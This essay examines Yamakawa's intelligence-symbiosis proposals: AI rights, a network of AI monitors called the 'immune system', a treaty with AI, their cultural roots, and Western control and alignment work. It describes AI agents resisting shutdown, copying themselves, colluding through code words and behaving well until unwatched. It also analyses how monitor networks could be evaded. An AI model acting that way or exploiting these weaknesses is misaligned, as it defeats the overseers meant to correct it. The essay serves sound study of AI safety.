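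AlphaGo shows how quickly such value can disappear. It learned the board game go partly from human games and beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed it the following year without using any human games.

At a public meeting in July 2025, someone asked Yamakawa what humans could offer AIs. According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he answered that biological societies had become robust over a very long time, and that AIs, lacking such a history, could use them as a reference. Another participant hoped that AI would respect the complexity life had developed over four billion years of evolution, but the participants concluded that this would remain uncertain until highly capable AIs arrived. A superintelligence might well want to study living societies for a while, but it would no longer need them once it had learned what it could,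 just as AlphaGo Zero did not need human players to learn go.

The AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara gave the meeting a more cheerful example from shogi. Computers have completely surpassed human players, but the profession is thriving. Sota Fujii, who held all eight major titles at 21, trains with shogi programs on a powerful computer he built himself. The example shows that people can remain valuable to one another after AI outperforms them, but Fujii's audience and sponsors are human, so his success gives no reason to think an AI would value him.

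### Ten principles for human survival

Under Yamakawa's draft principles for human survival, humanity should understand AI and adapt to it, develop abilities that AI lacks, decentralise society, protect human dignity and rights, and become more resilient. It should also pass on education and culture, treat AI as a partner, think long-term, respect diversity, and behave ethically, which includes avoiding conflicts between humans.

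Four of the ten mention living under the control of AI. One of these is that humanity should create a legal framework to protect its rights in that situation. But a law protects people only if someone can enforce it, and people under an AI's control couldn't enforce it against the AI. They would also have to decentralise society before any single AI dominated it. They could keep teaching their children and respecting one another's cultures as long as the AI left them alone, but this would not give the AI a reason to leave them alone.

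### Trust, threats and bluffs

The agenda includes preparing for conflict as well as partnership. Yamakawa suggests that people could develop ways to attack a superintelligence, run simulated attacks on it, or bluff about being able to shut it down. He warns that such measures need careful thought because they could destroy trust. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Hayashi later proposed "cognitive warfare against AI", meaning attempts to influence what groups of AI agents believe. Such attempts could also destroy trust.

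Trust can survive a threat that both sides know about. A bank may trust a borrower and still reserve the right to take the house, because the borrower agreed to those terms. A bluff works only while the other side doesn't know it is a bluff, and Yamakawa published this one on a public forum, where any AI trained on the internet can read about it. A superintelligence that caught people lying about their weapons would also have reason to doubt their other promises, including those in a treaty.

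Yamakawa lists these measures under making superintelligence more robust against aggression. Simulated attacks would help it find and repair its weaknesses, but the better it resisted attack, the less people could deter it. Researchers would have to choose between making it invulnerable and preserving people's ability to threaten it.

### Rights for AI

Okamoto, who works at a law and patent firm, has taken the opposite approach in a series of technical reports on human rights for AI. *Alignment and Human Rights (AI Rights) of Artificial General Intelligence* (Okamoto, 2023) describes an AGI with a model of the world, a problem-solving engine and an evaluation function, which judges how good or bad things are. Okamoto proposes that such an AGI should have the rights to stop solving problems, to stop evaluating, and to stay in a state where it doesn't distinguish subject from object. The last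 right presumably means it could stop dividing the world into itself and everything else. Okamoto also proposes a "volatile" evaluation function that would prevent evaluations from becoming linked to a subject. An AI designed this way might have less reason to put its own interests above others'.

All three are rights to stop doing something. They don't include a right to survive, own property or use more computers, so an AI that exercised them would become less active and probably less dangerous. They would still cause trouble for its users. For example, a hospital whose diagnostic AI could lawfully stop work at any moment would need a replacement ready.

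The later reports are more ambitious. *Human Rights (AI Rights) and Consciousness of AGI* (Okamoto, 2024) offers a proof, under certain assumptions, that AI rights are necessary. It also presents a theory of consciousness and a design intended to promote an AI's well-being. *Legal Personality and AI Rights of AGI* (Okamoto, 2025) discusses legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property and sue. Okamoto writes that AI rights are mainly for the benefit of AI but can also contribute to symbiosis. Okamoto's *AI Alignment and Constitution* proposes an AI that would consult Japan's constitution and laws to protect the values of others, including human rights and AI rights.

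In the 2024 article on brain-like AI, Yamakawa argues that if an AI reacts to its circumstances with something like pain, moral consistency requires people to recognise its dignity and sovereignty as those of a new species. He suggests "mutual alignment", in which humans and superintelligence adjust to each other. Sovereignty would go much further than the AI rights Okamoto describes, because a sovereign AI could claim land and power stations. Later that year, Yamakawa and colleagues included AI well-being among the aims of PSS.

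A court could enforce the rights Okamoto proposes against a company that owned an AI. An AI beyond anyone's control could stop work without a court's help, so these rights would mainly protect AIs that people still had power over. People would be relying on a superintelligence to treat them as they had treated its predecessors, and nothing would compel it to. It might even respect rights in principle but decide that only beings as intelligent as itself have them.

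### The Philadelphia workshop

The PSS workshop, one of 49 at that year's AAAI conference, took place in Philadelphia on 3 March 2025. Alon, Annunziata and colleagues write in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference* that the organisers accepted 12 papers, eight of which were presented as talks. Topics included AI rights, consciousness and brain-machine interfaces. Endo's paper on supporting AI's moral development won the best paper prize.

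The keynote speakers had no shared programme. Yamakawa presented the Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis, while Yampolskiy argued that superintelligence is inherently hard to explain, predict or control. Mark Miller, chief scientist of the software company Agoric, recommended decentralised systems such as those built on blockchains, and criticised centralised governance for its historical failures. He also expected human skills to lose their economic value, and suggested a "universal basic capital" to help people survive. If this meant giving everyone a share in the economy's assets, people could live off AI's work without being useful to it, but only as long as AI respected human property.

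Evan Miyazono, the head of Atlas Computing, argued that rules work better for AI safety than values do. He wants people to write precise safety specifications and have computers check that an AI meets them. This approach is closer to conventional control than to hoping that AIs develop good values for themselves.

### The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto

On 13 June 2025, Yamakawa published *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* under his own name and called for signatures at Interop Tokyo, a technology exhibition. In its single sentence, he says he believes humanity's best hope for a sustainable future is for diverse intelligences, including humans and AIs, to "live in symbiosis and flourish together", protecting one another's well-being and preventing catastrophes.

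The sentence commits signatories to very little. Both someone who wants people to keep an off switch for every AI and someone who wants AI to govern could sign it. Yamakawa scheduled an explanatory note for release with the signature pages on 12 June and outlined his strategy in the announcement. He wants people to encourage the most advanced AIs to respect the well-being of diverse intelligences, build good relations with them, use them to keep society safe, and help society adapt to changing values. He also wants people to suppress, in the short term, human conflicts that would harm those AIs. People would take on this last obligation immediately, but any benefit in return would depend on the AIs.

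Nine people had signed by 10 June. They included Matsubara and Shunichi Amari, a pioneer of the mathematics of neural networks, as well as a philosopher, a manga artist and the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase. Yampolskiy, Miller and Miyazono also signed, but all three had given keynotes at Yamakawa's workshop in March, so their signatures are only weak evidence of wider interest abroad.

### What "on equal terms" could mean

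In the announcement, Yamakawa calls for "equal coexistence with AI" and for humans and AIs to pursue well-being on equal terms. In *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, Yamakawa also asks people to accept AI as a partner instead of thinking in terms of master and servant.

Humans and a superintelligence can't have equal power. They could receive equal concern, with everyone's well-being counting the same, but humans might then get a tiny share of resources if digital minds greatly outnumbered them. Equality before the law offers humans more. A tenant can sue a rich landlord and win because the state is stronger than both and makes the landlord obey the ruling. For humans to have this equality with a superintelligence, something would have to be stronger than it, and the only plausible candidate is a group of other AIs.

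Matsubara doesn't think that symbiosis requires equality. According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he argued that an AI can be both a tool and a partner, as shogi programs are for professional players, and asked whether people already live in symbiosis with their smartphones. This makes symbiosis easier to accept, but a shogi program has no plans of its own, so the example describes a world in which people are still in control.

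### How the AI immune system would work

In the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System (AIS)*, Yamakawa's group describes a worldwide network of AI systems that would monitor one another and stop dangerous behaviour within 15 to 30 seconds. The name refers to the body's ability to fight unfamiliar germs. The technical report *About a defensive-AI network to protect Ais* (2024) similarly recommends fitting every system containing AI with a device that can monitor it and intervene.

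Suppose an AI agent at a bank starts copying itself to other machines. A sensor watching the agent's activity detects the change. A local guardian combines this warning with others and isolates the agent or limits its computing power. If copies appear at other banks, a regional hub takes over, and thousands of monitors there can agree on a response within one to three seconds. A global layer then shares the pattern so that other regions can recognise it.

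The group plans to reduce the role of people in stages.

| Period | What the system does by itself | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | Detects threats and recommends responses | Make the decisions |
| 2027–2032 | Deals with known threats | Help with new kinds of threat |
| 2032–2035 | Runs almost entirely by itself | Very little |

In the final stage, the system would also watch for catastrophic actions by humans. While people were still part of the process, it would first try dialogue, restriction and isolation, then refer the most serious threats to them. The main reason for building the system, however, is that people respond too slowly. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now* gives the example of an error that spreads through 50 or more systems in tens of seconds, while people notice it after ten minutes and can act only after thirty. Referring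 the most serious threats to people would therefore delay the response, but without that step the system would make the gravest decisions alone.

At the second public dialogue, in July 2025, Hayashi gave another reason for wanting such a system. He and Takahashi had proved that an idealised, perfectly intelligent agent maximises its "empowerment", the range of actions open to it. Hayashi concluded that a highly intelligent AI would deviate from human instructions and pursue its own objectives. This doesn't necessarily follow, because an agent can want many options and still choose to obey. But an AI that wanted to keep its options open would have a reason to resist being switched off.

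### Whether AI monitors could catch a superintelligence

Yampolskiy argues that people can't reliably monitor an AI that surpasses them, and that AI monitors can't do so accurately either, mainly because nobody can predict what new abilities an AI will develop. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter replies that most of his case assumes human monitors, so replacing them with AIs removes or weakens many of his arguments. Its system would rely mainly on detecting unusual behaviour after it starts, which doesn't require predicting it. Detection at that point is enough for a fraud that a bank can reverse, but not for an action that does irreparable damage within the first 15 seconds.

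The group also argues that deceiving a whole network becomes exponentially harder as the number of monitors grows. If each of *n* monitors independently misses a rogue agent with probability *q*, the chance that they all miss it is

*q*<sup>*n*</sup>.

If ten monitors each miss one rogue agent in five, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss the same agent is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But monitors that run on similar models are likely to share blind spots. If there is even a 1% chance that a rogue agent has found a trick that fools them all, its chance of escaping detection is at least 1%, however many monitors there are.

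The calculation also assumes that the system acts as soon as one monitor flags an agent. If six of the ten had to flag it first, the rogue agent would escape about 3% of the time even without a shared blind spot. Acting on a single flag would catch more rogue agents but also cause many more false alarms, the equivalent of an autoimmune disease in the body. With a million agents, a check on each one every minute and one false alarm per million checks, the system would wrongly isolate 1,440 agents a day.

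The regional hubs would use a voting procedure designed to work even if some monitors are compromised. Standard procedures of this type work only if fewer than a third of the participants are compromised, so a hub with 1,000 monitors could tolerate up to 333 compromised ones. A superintelligence that took over 334 might block or corrupt a decision.

The designers therefore also want the monitors to keep an advantage in resources over the AIs they watch. Someone would have to enforce this crucial requirement on companies racing to give their own AIs more computing power. The group points out that nobody takes responsibility for infrastructure that would protect the whole industry.

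If the monitors kept their advantage, a rogue superintelligence would have to submit to their rules even if it disagreed with them. The immune system could therefore keep working after people had lost control, which makes it more useful than rights or principles. But people would then depend entirely on the monitors, and would have to align them well before giving up the power to correct them.

They would also have to agree on what the monitors should treat as deviant. Kazuya Saginawa, chief executive of the data science company bitgrit, asked about this at the second dialogue. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, Yamakawa expected evidence to settle disputes over facts, but thought disputes over values would need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist. Such coexistence is difficult when a monitor has seconds to decide whether to shut an agent down. The agent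 must either keep running or stop, even if one country's rules allow what another's prohibit. The panel also discussed how to monitor AI from abroad whose workings nobody can inspect, and stressed the importance of domestic data centres.

### A treaty with AI

The Mutual Benefit Treaty is meant to bring such systems into use worldwide. *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes it as an international framework for joint defence by humans and AIs that would also make society sustainable after the singularity. Yamakawa thinks friendly AIs could stabilise human society and even manage its catastrophic technologies. That could greatly reduce the risk of nuclear war, for instance, but people who handed over their weapons would lose much of their power to punish an AI that broke the treaty.

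It is also unclear who would sign for the AIs. A country signs through its government, and later governments inherit the obligation. An AI can copy and rewrite itself, so the treaty would have to specify whether one copy's promise binds the other copies and any new version with different goals. If states alone signed, they could make companies comply, but that would help only while the companies controlled their AIs.

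The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter proposes enforcing international agreements with "smart treaty hooks", which would turn the agreements into computer code that automatically flags violations. This method would suit a limit on a data centre's electricity use, provided that nobody tampered with the meter, but a promise to protect people's well-being would be much harder to write as code. Something else, presumably the immune system, would still have to stop the violations that the code flagged.

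Weak parties have little historical reason to rely on promises alone. In 1868 the United States recognised the Black Hills as Sioux land by treaty, but it took them in 1877 after prospectors found gold there. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux compensation in 1980, but even with courts that could order the government to pay, they did not get the land back.

A superintelligence would have a reason to keep the treaty while it needed human workers, or while other AIs would punish it for breaking its word. People would do best to negotiate early, when they have the most to offer. But a superintelligence that emerged after an early treaty was signed might see no reason to honour a bargain made by weaker AIs.

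### Human organisations that AIs trust

Yamakawa's remaining measure is "resilient human organizations", decentralised groups of people that AIs trust and that would help lead the transition from human to AI government. Such groups could keep essential services going during a crisis, and a superintelligence could not disable all of them by taking over a single headquarters.

However, requiring groups to have AI's trust could exclude those best at protecting human interests. An AI that wanted more power would probably trust people willing to give it more, so a group that insisted on keeping an off switch might not qualify. People could choose the groups themselves, for example by election, and require them to answer to voters. But that safeguard would last only as long as human government, and Yamakawa's plan ends with AI in charge.

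### What the group has built and who supports it

The first practical test of the immune system was a competition that ran from 1 April to 31 May 2026. bitgrit (2026) offered prizes of $1,500, $1,000 and $500 for models that could detect harmful conversations between AI agents, and planned to announce the winners on 30 June. Participants could use open models but not commercial ones such as GPT or Claude, and their programs had to run on one modest graphics processor. These limits suit the lightweight sensors in the group's design.

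According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, the competition's test cases come from insurance, where AI agents that assess claims might conspire to inflate them and share the extra money. The agents discuss this openly at first and use code words later. Entrants have to distinguish such conspiracies from cooperation that benefits everyone, including the humans involved. Recorded conversations can test this ability, but a real rogue agent would change its behaviour to avoid detection, which the agents in a recording can't do. The competition also didn't involve isolating an agent or getting monitors to agree.

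Saginawa said at the second dialogue that bitgrit had already built a system of digital certificates for AI models, which it combines with human review. The certificates prove who made a model and that nobody has tampered with it. That would help investigators trace a rogue agent to its source, but a dangerous model can have a valid certificate.

Yamakawa held four public dialogues between July and December 2025 to win over people who hesitated to sign the manifesto. The work then gained a permanent organisation, the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter (2026), whose council of 14 includes specialists in legal philosophy, neuroscience and the sociology of risk. When it opened, the chapter had not yet written its mission statement and was seeking research funding and technical partners for the immune system. It invites donations through its parent organisation, ALIGN, on its *Donation* page.

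In 2025, NDTV reported "dozens of signatories" and a lot of interest among Japanese academics. By comparison, hundreds of AI leaders had signed a 2023 statement calling for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The columnist expected Yamakawa's warning to "fall on deaf ears" because AI development has its own momentum, but welcomed it as a timely contribution to a debate that had languished.

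In *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, participants suggest two reasons why support was growing slowly. People who expect AI to overtake humans very quickly find symbiosis unrealistic and worry more about domination. Employees of AI companies may agree with the manifesto privately but find it hard to say so, because their employers officially describe AI as a tool. This is a serious obstacle for the immune system, which would need those companies to let outside monitors watch their agents.

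No government is known to have adopted the manifesto, the immune system or the treaty. Japan's AI Safety Institute, J-AISI (2025), defines AI safety in terms of a "human-centric approach" and lists risks such as unfairness, misuse of personal data and attacks on AI systems. *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes international cooperation, including the Hiroshima AI Process, which began in May 2023 under Japan's G7 presidency. Diplomats could use such talks to negotiate shared monitoring of AI agents without deciding whether AI is an equal partner, but a treaty with AI as a party would require them to recognise it as more than a technology.

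## How far the ideas come from Japanese culture

Yamakawa presents the Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto as a distinctly Japanese contribution to the world. He writes in its announcement that it draws on "Japan's cultural tradition of welcoming non-human entities (such as robots) as companions" and on "the spirit of harmony". If the proposals depend on this tradition, people who don't share it have less reason to accept them. The tradition could also lead people who do share it to wrongly expect AI to be as friendly as the robots they grew up with.

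### The case for a cultural origin

In the 2017 interview, the Future of Life Institute asked Yamakawa whether the Japanese see AI differently from people in the West. He answered that people everywhere have more in common than not, but described a traditional belief that spirits, called kami, dwell in all things. In his view, this belief blurs the boundary between humans and other living things, and also between humans and robots, which is why Japanese comics and animation have long shown robots living alongside people. His examples were Astro Boy, a robot boy with superhuman strength, and Doraemon, a robot cat from the future.

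Scholars call this attitude "techno-animism", after animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural things. The philosopher Kureha traces the idea in *日本人とロボット* (roughly, "The Japanese and robots", 2021) to a lecture that the anthropologist Tadao Umesao gave at a design congress in Kyoto in 1973. Umesao said that as cities replaced the countryside, the gods were moving from plants and animals into buildings, machines and tools. He pointed out that people hung New Year decorations on their cars and offered rice cakes to their telephones and televisions.

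In the boldest version, which Gygi quotes in *Robot Companions*, the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson calls robots "living things within the Shinto universe", Shinto being Japan's indigenous religion. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a similar argument by Naho Kitano, who adds that the Japanese put little effort into robot ethics because they assume that designers will make robots respect society's values. *Robots seen from the perspectives of Japanese culture, philosophy, ethics and aida* (Nakada, 2019) draws instead on the twentieth-century philosophers Kitaro Nishida and Tetsuro Watsuji and the concept of *aida*, or "betweenness". If relationships make someone a person, a robot could be a companion whatever happens inside it.

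According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Matsubara "almost reflexively said yes" when Yamakawa asked him to sign the manifesto, which he attributed to reading Astro Boy as a child. He suggested that people in Christian cultures find symbiosis harder to accept because they regard humans as rulers of the world. The participants also hoped for many AIs with different values, like Shinto's "eight million gods", instead of a single ruler. On this account, people raised with one all-powerful God would be more likely than a Japanese group to imagine superintelligence as a single all-powerful machine rather than many AIs.

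### What surveys show about robots and AI

Kureha points out that believing a thing has a soul is different from being friendly to it. Someone who hits a faulty television may be treating it as a living thing, but they aren't being kind to it.

The evidence supports the idea that Japanese people are more likely than people in some Western countries to believe that objects can have souls. In a 1999 survey, Japanese respondents were more likely than high-school and university students in Britain and Ireland to say that both living and non-living things have life or a spirit. A 2020 comparison found that Japanese students were also more likely than American students to say that a soul can dwell in an object.

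The evidence on friendliness is much weaker. Kureha reviews four comparisons of attitudes to robots, by the teams of Bartneck, Nomura, MacDorman and Haring.

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues, 2007 | People in seven countries, surveyed online | Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were less positive than expected |
| Nomura and colleagues, 2008 | University students in Japan, South Korea and the United States | Koreans and Americans had both good and bad images of robots, while the Japanese had neither very strongly |
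| MacDorman and colleagues, 2009 | University teachers in Japan and the United States | The Japanese were more positive in a questionnaire, but a test of automatic associations found no difference |
| Haring and colleagues, 2014 | University students in Japan and Europe | Both groups were equally positive |

MacDorman and colleagues suspected that participants wanted to look more favourable to robots than they were. If so, the questionnaire may have measured what the Japanese teachers thought they ought to feel. Japanese participants in the 2014 study preferred human-shaped robots more strongly than the Europeans did, and a later comparison with Britain had a similar result. But in a 2017 comparison with the United States, the Americans felt more comfortable with such robots than the Japanese did.

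Students and university teachers are a poor sample of any country, and robots in 2014 could do very little. A newer Pew Research Center survey asked adults in many countries about AI in daily life. No more than three in ten in any country, including Japan, said they were mainly excited. In South Korea, where Christians outnumber Buddhists, only 16% were mainly concerned. Matsubara would presumably have expected more worry there, though one country isn't enough to refute his explanation.

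None of these surveys asked about living on equal terms with a superintelligence, and someone fond of a robot dog might dread that. The response to the manifesto is a more direct test, though a small one. According to the announcement of the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, over 170 people had signed within about a month. The organisers wanted thousands, but many people were hesitating. Evidently, a shared tradition had not made the idea easy to accept, even in Japan.

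Friendliness towards machines also doesn't show that symbiosis would work, because human survival would depend on how AI treats people. The comics leave this problem out. Doraemon has gadgets that could conquer the world, but he is already aligned and uses them to help a struggling schoolboy. The stories don't have to explain how he was made that way.

### Whether the tradition is old

Many writers trace the Japanese attitude to robots back to an ancient harmony with nature. Kureha cites scholars who doubt that this harmony existed. The Japanese held memorial services for the whales they killed, but Ikuo Nakamura, a scholar of religion, argues that they did so out of fear, not kindness. Conrad Totman found that Japan twice nearly ruined its forests before it industrialised. The second time, the shogun's government and the villages saved them by planting trees and restricting felling, for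 practical reasons. In a 2015 survey, Koreans tended to see nature as a partner in symbiosis, while the Japanese and Americans tended to see it as scenery.

Some Japanese folklore gives readers as much reason to fear a machine with a soul as to welcome it. In stories that go back to at least the Muromachi period (roughly 1336 to 1573), old tools acquire spirits and may curse people.

Gygi argues that historians know very little about early Shinto. The picture of it as a gentle nature religion in which all beings are equal comes largely from a group of Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s, and the government has since used it to promote Japan as a "robot kingdom". Gygi notes that many factories held ceremonies to consecrate new robots in the early 1980s but stopped once robots became common, which suggests that workers did not really believe every robot was sacred.

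Gygi accepts that objects can seem alive in Japan, but attributes this to technique. For example, a Buddhist statue becomes a real presence of the Buddha only after a ceremony to open its eyes, so worshippers evidently don't think it was alive beforehand.

Japanese workers may also have accepted industrial robots for more ordinary reasons. Kureha mentions lifetime employment, since a welder who can't lose his job has little reason to fear a welding machine. If that was the main reason, this acceptance may not last now that fewer jobs are secure.

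Japan's acceptance of robots also has limits. In 2011, the city of Nanto entered Paro, a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby seal, in a family register, with its Japanese inventor listed as its father. Foreigners who have lived in Japan for decades can't have a register of their own unless they become citizens. Robertson concludes that Japan gives special treatment to whoever belongs to the Japanese nation, human or robot. If so, a superintelligence built in California might not be accepted in the same way.

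Kureha compares techno-animism with "econationalism", the belief that a country can solve environmental problems by spreading its own values around the world. The participants in the first symbiosis dialogue similarly wanted to spread a philosophy of symbiosis that they considered well suited to Japan's intellectual climate.

The cultural influence on the movement is easier to find in post-war comics than in ancient religion. Astro Boy first appeared in the early 1950s, and Matsubara says the character shaped his whole career.

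### What the papers argue from

In the 2024 proposal for Post-Singularity Symbiosis, Yamakawa writes that the field "does not rely on any particular culture or ideology". He adds that because he is Japanese, his culture will undoubtedly influence the concept. He thinks this gives it a unique perspective but could also bias it, so he asks for ideas from other cultures.

His citations support the first statement. Apart from his own papers, he cites 13 lead authors and one company in the text of the proposal, none of them Japanese. He bases the claim that a superintelligence would try to survive on Bostrom and on Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist who described the basic drives of advanced AI in 2008. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, another American, on the difficulty of preserving human values, and Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley, on how an AI could learn them.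 He doesn't mention Shinto or Buddhism.

The other papers also draw on ideas from outside Japanese culture. The three stages of human retirement come from Tegmark, and the principle that intelligence will keep improving comes from Dick. Torres provides the closest comparison for an AI peacekeeper. Takahashi's case for an ecosystem uses thermodynamics and theorems about computer networks. He made it in 2018, seven years before participants at the dialogue compared such an ecosystem to the eight million gods. None of these arguments depends on claims about kami.

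Citations show what an argument rests on, but not always where its author first got the idea. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that he had twice reached an idea before learning that someone abroad had it too. He was writing his thesis on reinforcement learning when Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning, now a famous method, and didn't hear of it for about two years. In the late 1990s he recognised the importance of AI that improves itself, and learned only about ten years later that others had thought of it long before. He may also have reached some of Bostrom's conclusions independently. But he would have done so as an engineer thinking about the same machines, and not necessarily because of Japanese culture.

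The life revolution paper comes closest to a classical East Asian ideal, because its digital rulers are content with the resources they need. Laozi, the legendary founder of Taoism, taught that whoever knows contentment is rich, and a stone basin at the Ryoan-ji temple in Kyoto has a similar inscription. Yamakawa and Matsuo base their argument on exponential replication and dormant agents, however, rather than on this teaching.

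For comparison, the Kyoto philosopher Yasuo Deguchi does argue from East Asian thought. His *人〈わたし〉と人格をもったAI〈e-ひと〉が共生する〈WE社会〉へ* (roughly, "Towards a 'WE society' in which people live in symbiosis with AI that has personhood"; Deguchi 2024) starts from what people can't do. Nobody can ride a bicycle alone, because riding also takes roads, traffic signals, oxygen and gravity, and the rider can't fully control any of these. He presents this view as a modern version of a tradition of "holy fools", for whom a lack of cleverness is a virtue. He traces that tradition through Laozi, the Lotus Sutra and the medieval Buddhist teacher Shinran.

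Deguchi and Yamakawa both hold that people can't have full control, but they mean different things. Deguchi argues that nobody has ever had it, even over a bicycle, while Yamakawa argues that people will lose control because AI will become more intelligent than they are. Deguchi's argument gives no reason to expect a disaster, since people usually ride bicycles safely without controlling gravity. If Yamakawa's papers had grown out of Buddhism or Taoism, one would expect them to make Deguchi's kind of argument.

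### Japanese researchers who want to keep control

Koichi Hori, the University of Tokyo researcher who warned about interactions between AI systems, took a very different view in an essay he submitted to a government panel in October 2016. He argues that AI should amplify people's intelligence, not replace them. He proposes that AI be transparent, able to explain itself, traceable and controllable, and calls controllability the most important of the four. As an experienced engineer, he finds it hard to believe that any engineer could accept an uncontrollable machine.

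Hori considers Yamakawa's main premise and draws the opposite conclusion. He asks whether the singularity is by definition the point at which control fails, and answers that people should do whatever they can to avoid reaching it. He doubts that people could directly control every AI system in society, so he proposes "guardian AI", which would monitor other systems and prevent undesirable results. Each person could adjust their own guardian, much as they choose antivirus software.

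This is quite similar to the AI immune system that Yamakawa's group proposed nine years later, but Hori has no plan for AI to take over government. "I do not want AI that determines what I should do," he writes. He had heard quite a few people say they could accept human extinction through AI as natural evolution, and he replies that it would not be natural because AI is an invention. He also expects AI that follows the guidelines to survive in the market because people will prefer it, whereas Yamakawa expects selection to favour AIs that maintain themselves.

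Other Japanese researchers doubt the premise of uncontrollable superintelligence or mean something else by symbiosis. In *The Conditions for Feasible AI Technology*, Nishigaki (2019) treats the singularity as a dream and wants researchers to work out first what AI can feasibly do. *Society with AI Symbionts*, from the research laboratory Sony CSL, describes AIs that live in symbiosis with a human "host". The host still has the intentions and experiences, and the AI acts as an extension of that person. Yamakawa also uses biological language, but Sony's AI would have no interests of its own to negotiate over.

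Conventional alignment also has supporters in Japan. Yamakawa's own Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter is part of ALIGN, which also works on standard alignment topics. Many Japanese specialists want humans to keep control, which would be hard to explain if Japanese culture led naturally to giving it up.

### What is homegrown, adopted and recombined

| Part of the proposals | Main sources | Origin |
|---|---|---|
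| AI's drive to survive | Bostrom, Omohundro | Adopted |
| Stages of human retirement | Tegmark's scenarios, arranged in order | Recombined |
| Ecosystem scenario | Bostrom's singleton and multipolar scenarios, physics, network theory | Recombined |
| Distributed goal management | Multi-agent planning, instrumental convergence | Recombined |
| Emergent machine ethics | Evolutionary game theory, alignment methods | Recombined |
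| AI as a companion, and many AIs as many gods | Post-war comics, Shinto imagery | Homegrown |

The group's most original work recombines ideas from abroad. Takahashi, for example, took Bostrom's scenarios and asked whether the laws of physics would let a single agent win. In 2017, Yamakawa called absorbing elements of other cultures a Japanese tradition in itself. But researchers everywhere build on foreign work, so the borrowing doesn't make the group's results particularly Japanese.

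The parts that come from Japanese culture mostly affect how the group presents its ideas and whom it attracts. The manifesto's first signatories included the manga artist Kyuri Yamada and Satoshi Hase, whose novel *Beatless* is about humanlike androids. The appeal to tradition is prominent in the manifesto and the public dialogues, where the group seeks support, but absent from the 2024 research proposal.

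Culture may still have influenced which questions the group asked. Growing up with Doraemon rather than *The Terminator* might make it more natural to ask how to live with a powerful machine than how to stop it. Readers can't tell from the papers whether this happened, because researchers rarely write down why a question occurred to them.

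## How the proposals differ from control and alignment

English-language researchers have also asked how people could live with a machine they can't stop, some of them long before the Japanese group did. Yamakawa leaves them out when contrasting control with symbiosis. So how new the proposals are depends on which English-language position they are compared with.

### Bostrom's control problem

Nick Bostrom popularized the term "control problem" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, explains that he divides it into two problems. A sponsor has to get developers to build the right thing, and the developers then have to get the AI to do what they want. Employers have always faced something like the first problem, but the second is new. Developers can't solve it just by watching how the AI behaves, because a clever AI could behave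 well until it no longer had to.

Bostrom considers two kinds of solution to the control problem. Capability control limits what the AI can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet. Motivation selection shapes its goals. He regards capability control as a temporary aid at best, since people would otherwise have to keep the AI confined forever. His control problem therefore includes alignment, and people could solve it and still have no power over the AI.

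Other writers use the term differently. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), on the legal status of AI, treats control and alignment as separate kinds of risk. The first is that people may be unable to contain or switch off a superintelligence, and the second is that its goals may not stay consistent with human values. Yamakawa is not the only writer to have blurred the two. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes to Bostrom a narrow sense of the term, in which humans stay in control, and to Stuart Russell a wider one, in which AI turns out well for people.

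### Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) assumed from the outset that people couldn't restrain an AI by force. He ruled out any safety measure that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because it would fail in the long run. He also thought extra safeguards would not save anyone if the AI stopped wanting to be friendly. He therefore wanted to give the AI a will that reached friendly decisions by itself, which he called "an act of creation, not persuasion or control". He still wanted safeguards, but expected a friendly AI to agree that it needed them in case its programmers had made a mistake.

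Yudkowsky also criticised people who picture AI as a slave, an ally or a friend, and then worry about revolt, betrayal or whether the friendship will last. He thought they were attributing human instincts to a machine that need not have them. This criticism is a problem for Yamakawa's talk of partners and trust. It does less damage to his main argument, because instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to resist people even if it feels no resentment.

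In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a friendly AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would obey him without helping him. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. The programmers would have no more say than anyone else. If people would not, on reflection, want such an AI, it would replace itself or shut down.

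Nobody gives this AI orders once it is running, and it does not have the fixed values that Yamakawa and his co-authors object to. Yudkowsky rejected lists of moral principles for AI partly because people today may look like barbarians to their descendants. He admitted that his plan has a more basic problem, which is that the technical challenge might be too hard or the idea of an extrapolated wish might turn out not to make sense.

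### Russell's uncertain machine

Russell's approach keeps people involved for longer. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he uses social media to show what can go wrong when a machine pursues a fixed objective. An algorithm told to maximise clicks can learn what users like, but it can also manipulate them until their clicks become easier to predict. Russell would instead build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, are uncertain what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. Such a machine has a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off.

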